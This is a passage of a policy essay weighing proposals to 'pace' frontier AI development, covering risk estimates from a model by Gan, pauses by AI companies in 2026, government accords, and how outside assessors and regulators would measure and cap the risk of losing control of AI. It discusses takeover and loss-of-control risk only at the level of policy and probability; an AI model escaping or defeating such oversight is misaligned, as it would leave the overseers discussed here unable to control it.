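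If customers give up services equivalent to about two months of their average use during development, mostly near the start, the risk falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than a further percentage point. On these assumptions, a government could reduce the risk considerably without letting a rival country catch up or asking it to slow down.

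But a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe is still enormous, and the policy works only if research labelled as safety work makes AI safer. Gan also notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If capability research takes that much, it becomes the cheaper source, and the best policy again includes slowing development.

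### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* would predict this change, since a company with a smaller lead can take fewer precautions without falling behind. The new policy would therefore not lead Anthropic to pause when the race was closest.

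Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some work later that year. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* and, for the November measures, Freedom Bunker.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | Until when |
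|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before deployment | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
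| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No date given |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | January 2027, or later if safety work was not ready |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it could detect misuse better |

Anthropic said no incident had caused its November delay, so companies do not always wait for an accident before slowing down. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that it also planned to move another 100 employees to safety work. But it had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month. The Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies kept releasing advanced models and said they aimed to slow the pace of development, not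 stop it.

On Gan's assumptions, a six-week delay would achieve fairly little. Safety research at its usual rate would remove about 11 per cent of all later hazard in that time, or about 28 per cent if it used all the company's computing power. Yet six weeks is a long time in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

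Other company leaders were less willing to slow down. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold the results from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding results would prevent some misuse, but not an attack during internal testing like the one on Hugging Face. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September.

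### What governments agreed to

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps like embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

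China's response was also hostile. Romero reports that the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The accusation is partly fair, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. If Chinese leaders see pacing as a way to preserve an American lead, they have little reason to join.

Even so, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. The channel could help them respond to an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds. The agreement is useful for pacing mainly because it gives the two governments somewhere to discuss such limits.

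American legislation may become more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump could still veto it. For pacing to begin soon, he would have to change his mind, Congress would have to override his veto, or companies would have to agree on limits themselves.

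### Who would measure the danger?

An inspector can check how many chips a company uses for training, but nobody can directly observe a 1 per cent monthly risk of losing control of AI. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of a year without catastrophe would be 70 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would still be 48 per cent, so a year without catastrophe would be only weak evidence of which estimate was right.

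The AI Futures Project proposes averaging several outside assessors' estimates of a company's risk, with weights. It acknowledges that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a risk report by METR gives no numerical estimates. An average can also give one assessor too much influence. If four assessors estimate the risk at 0.8 per cent and a fifth says 3 per cent, the average is 1.24 per cent and the company breaks the limit. The median would still be 0.8 per cent, so one biased or badly mistaken assessor could not decide the result alone.

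Assessors also need access. Punto Informatico reports in *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not provided all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could technically comply with a reporting rule without revealing how it actually makes decisions.

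An assessor with full access may still lack the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework that would require a government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test frontier models before release. The agency could not block a model, and a company could release its model if the agency missed its deadline, so a government could weaken the rule by leaving the agency short of staff.

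An agency with the power to stop a model would restrain companies better, but would bring back much of the central control that supporters of pacing hope to avoid. Amodei wants a qualified agency to be able to extend his 60-to-90-day waiting period substantially at its own discretion, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. If the agency could keep extending the period, a short delay could become an indefinite ban on using new models for research. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure.

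The AI Futures Project recognises a similar danger in the rule it prefers, a cap on risk. This rule follows the danger from AI most closely, but it is also the easiest to abuse. A government could use it to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. Fixed shares of computing power would apply to every company equally, and outsiders could detect favouritism more easily.

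The American government already has some power over the pace of AI development. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reported. A pacing law could make such decisions more predictable by setting out the grounds for them and letting companies appeal to a court. Without those protections, the law would only give officials another way to intervene.

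### Too short a delay, or the first of many?

People who want a halt object that pacing leaves too much risk. In the AI Futures Project's own example, humanity would still have a 40 per cent chance of permanently losing control to AI. If the necessary research takes decades, as Barnett and Scher think it might, an extra year or two is unlikely to be enough. A slowdown could also make people less willing to accept a halt by persuading them that governments had dealt with the danger.

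Amodei replies that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without explaining why he believes it. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country took part. A yes would mean that Amodei's main objection to a halt is that it is unrealistic, while a no would mean he thinks the benefits of AI justify the risk that remains even when nobody is racing.

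Whether a 40 per cent risk would be a success depends on the alternative. It is much better than the 75 per cent risk of continuing development at full speed, but much worse than a halt that governments could enforce and later lift. Advocates of a halt can therefore support pacing as a temporary measure.

Critics of central control fear the opposite, that a temporary measure will become permanent. The AI Futures Project gives them some grounds. It argues for starting soon partly because early pacing would set a precedent for more later, and it wants national limits to become international as early as possible. A month before proposing its four rules, it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

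The United States can slow AI development on its own for only so long, because it would probably speed up again if China were about to overtake it. The AI Futures Project thinks this gives national rules only a year or so to work, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. But if an agreement removed the pressure from rivals, countries would lose one of their main reasons to end it.

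A long slowdown could also be dangerous to end. If companies kept adding chips while barred from using them for research, they could advance very quickly once the limits ended. In Gan's model, a three-year pause would leave them with 64 times as much computing power, enough to do capability research eight times as fast. Officials could then argue, perhaps correctly, that lifting the limits was too risky. Governments could reduce this problem by also limiting the growth of computing power, or by lifting the limits gradually, but both would keep officials in charge for longer.
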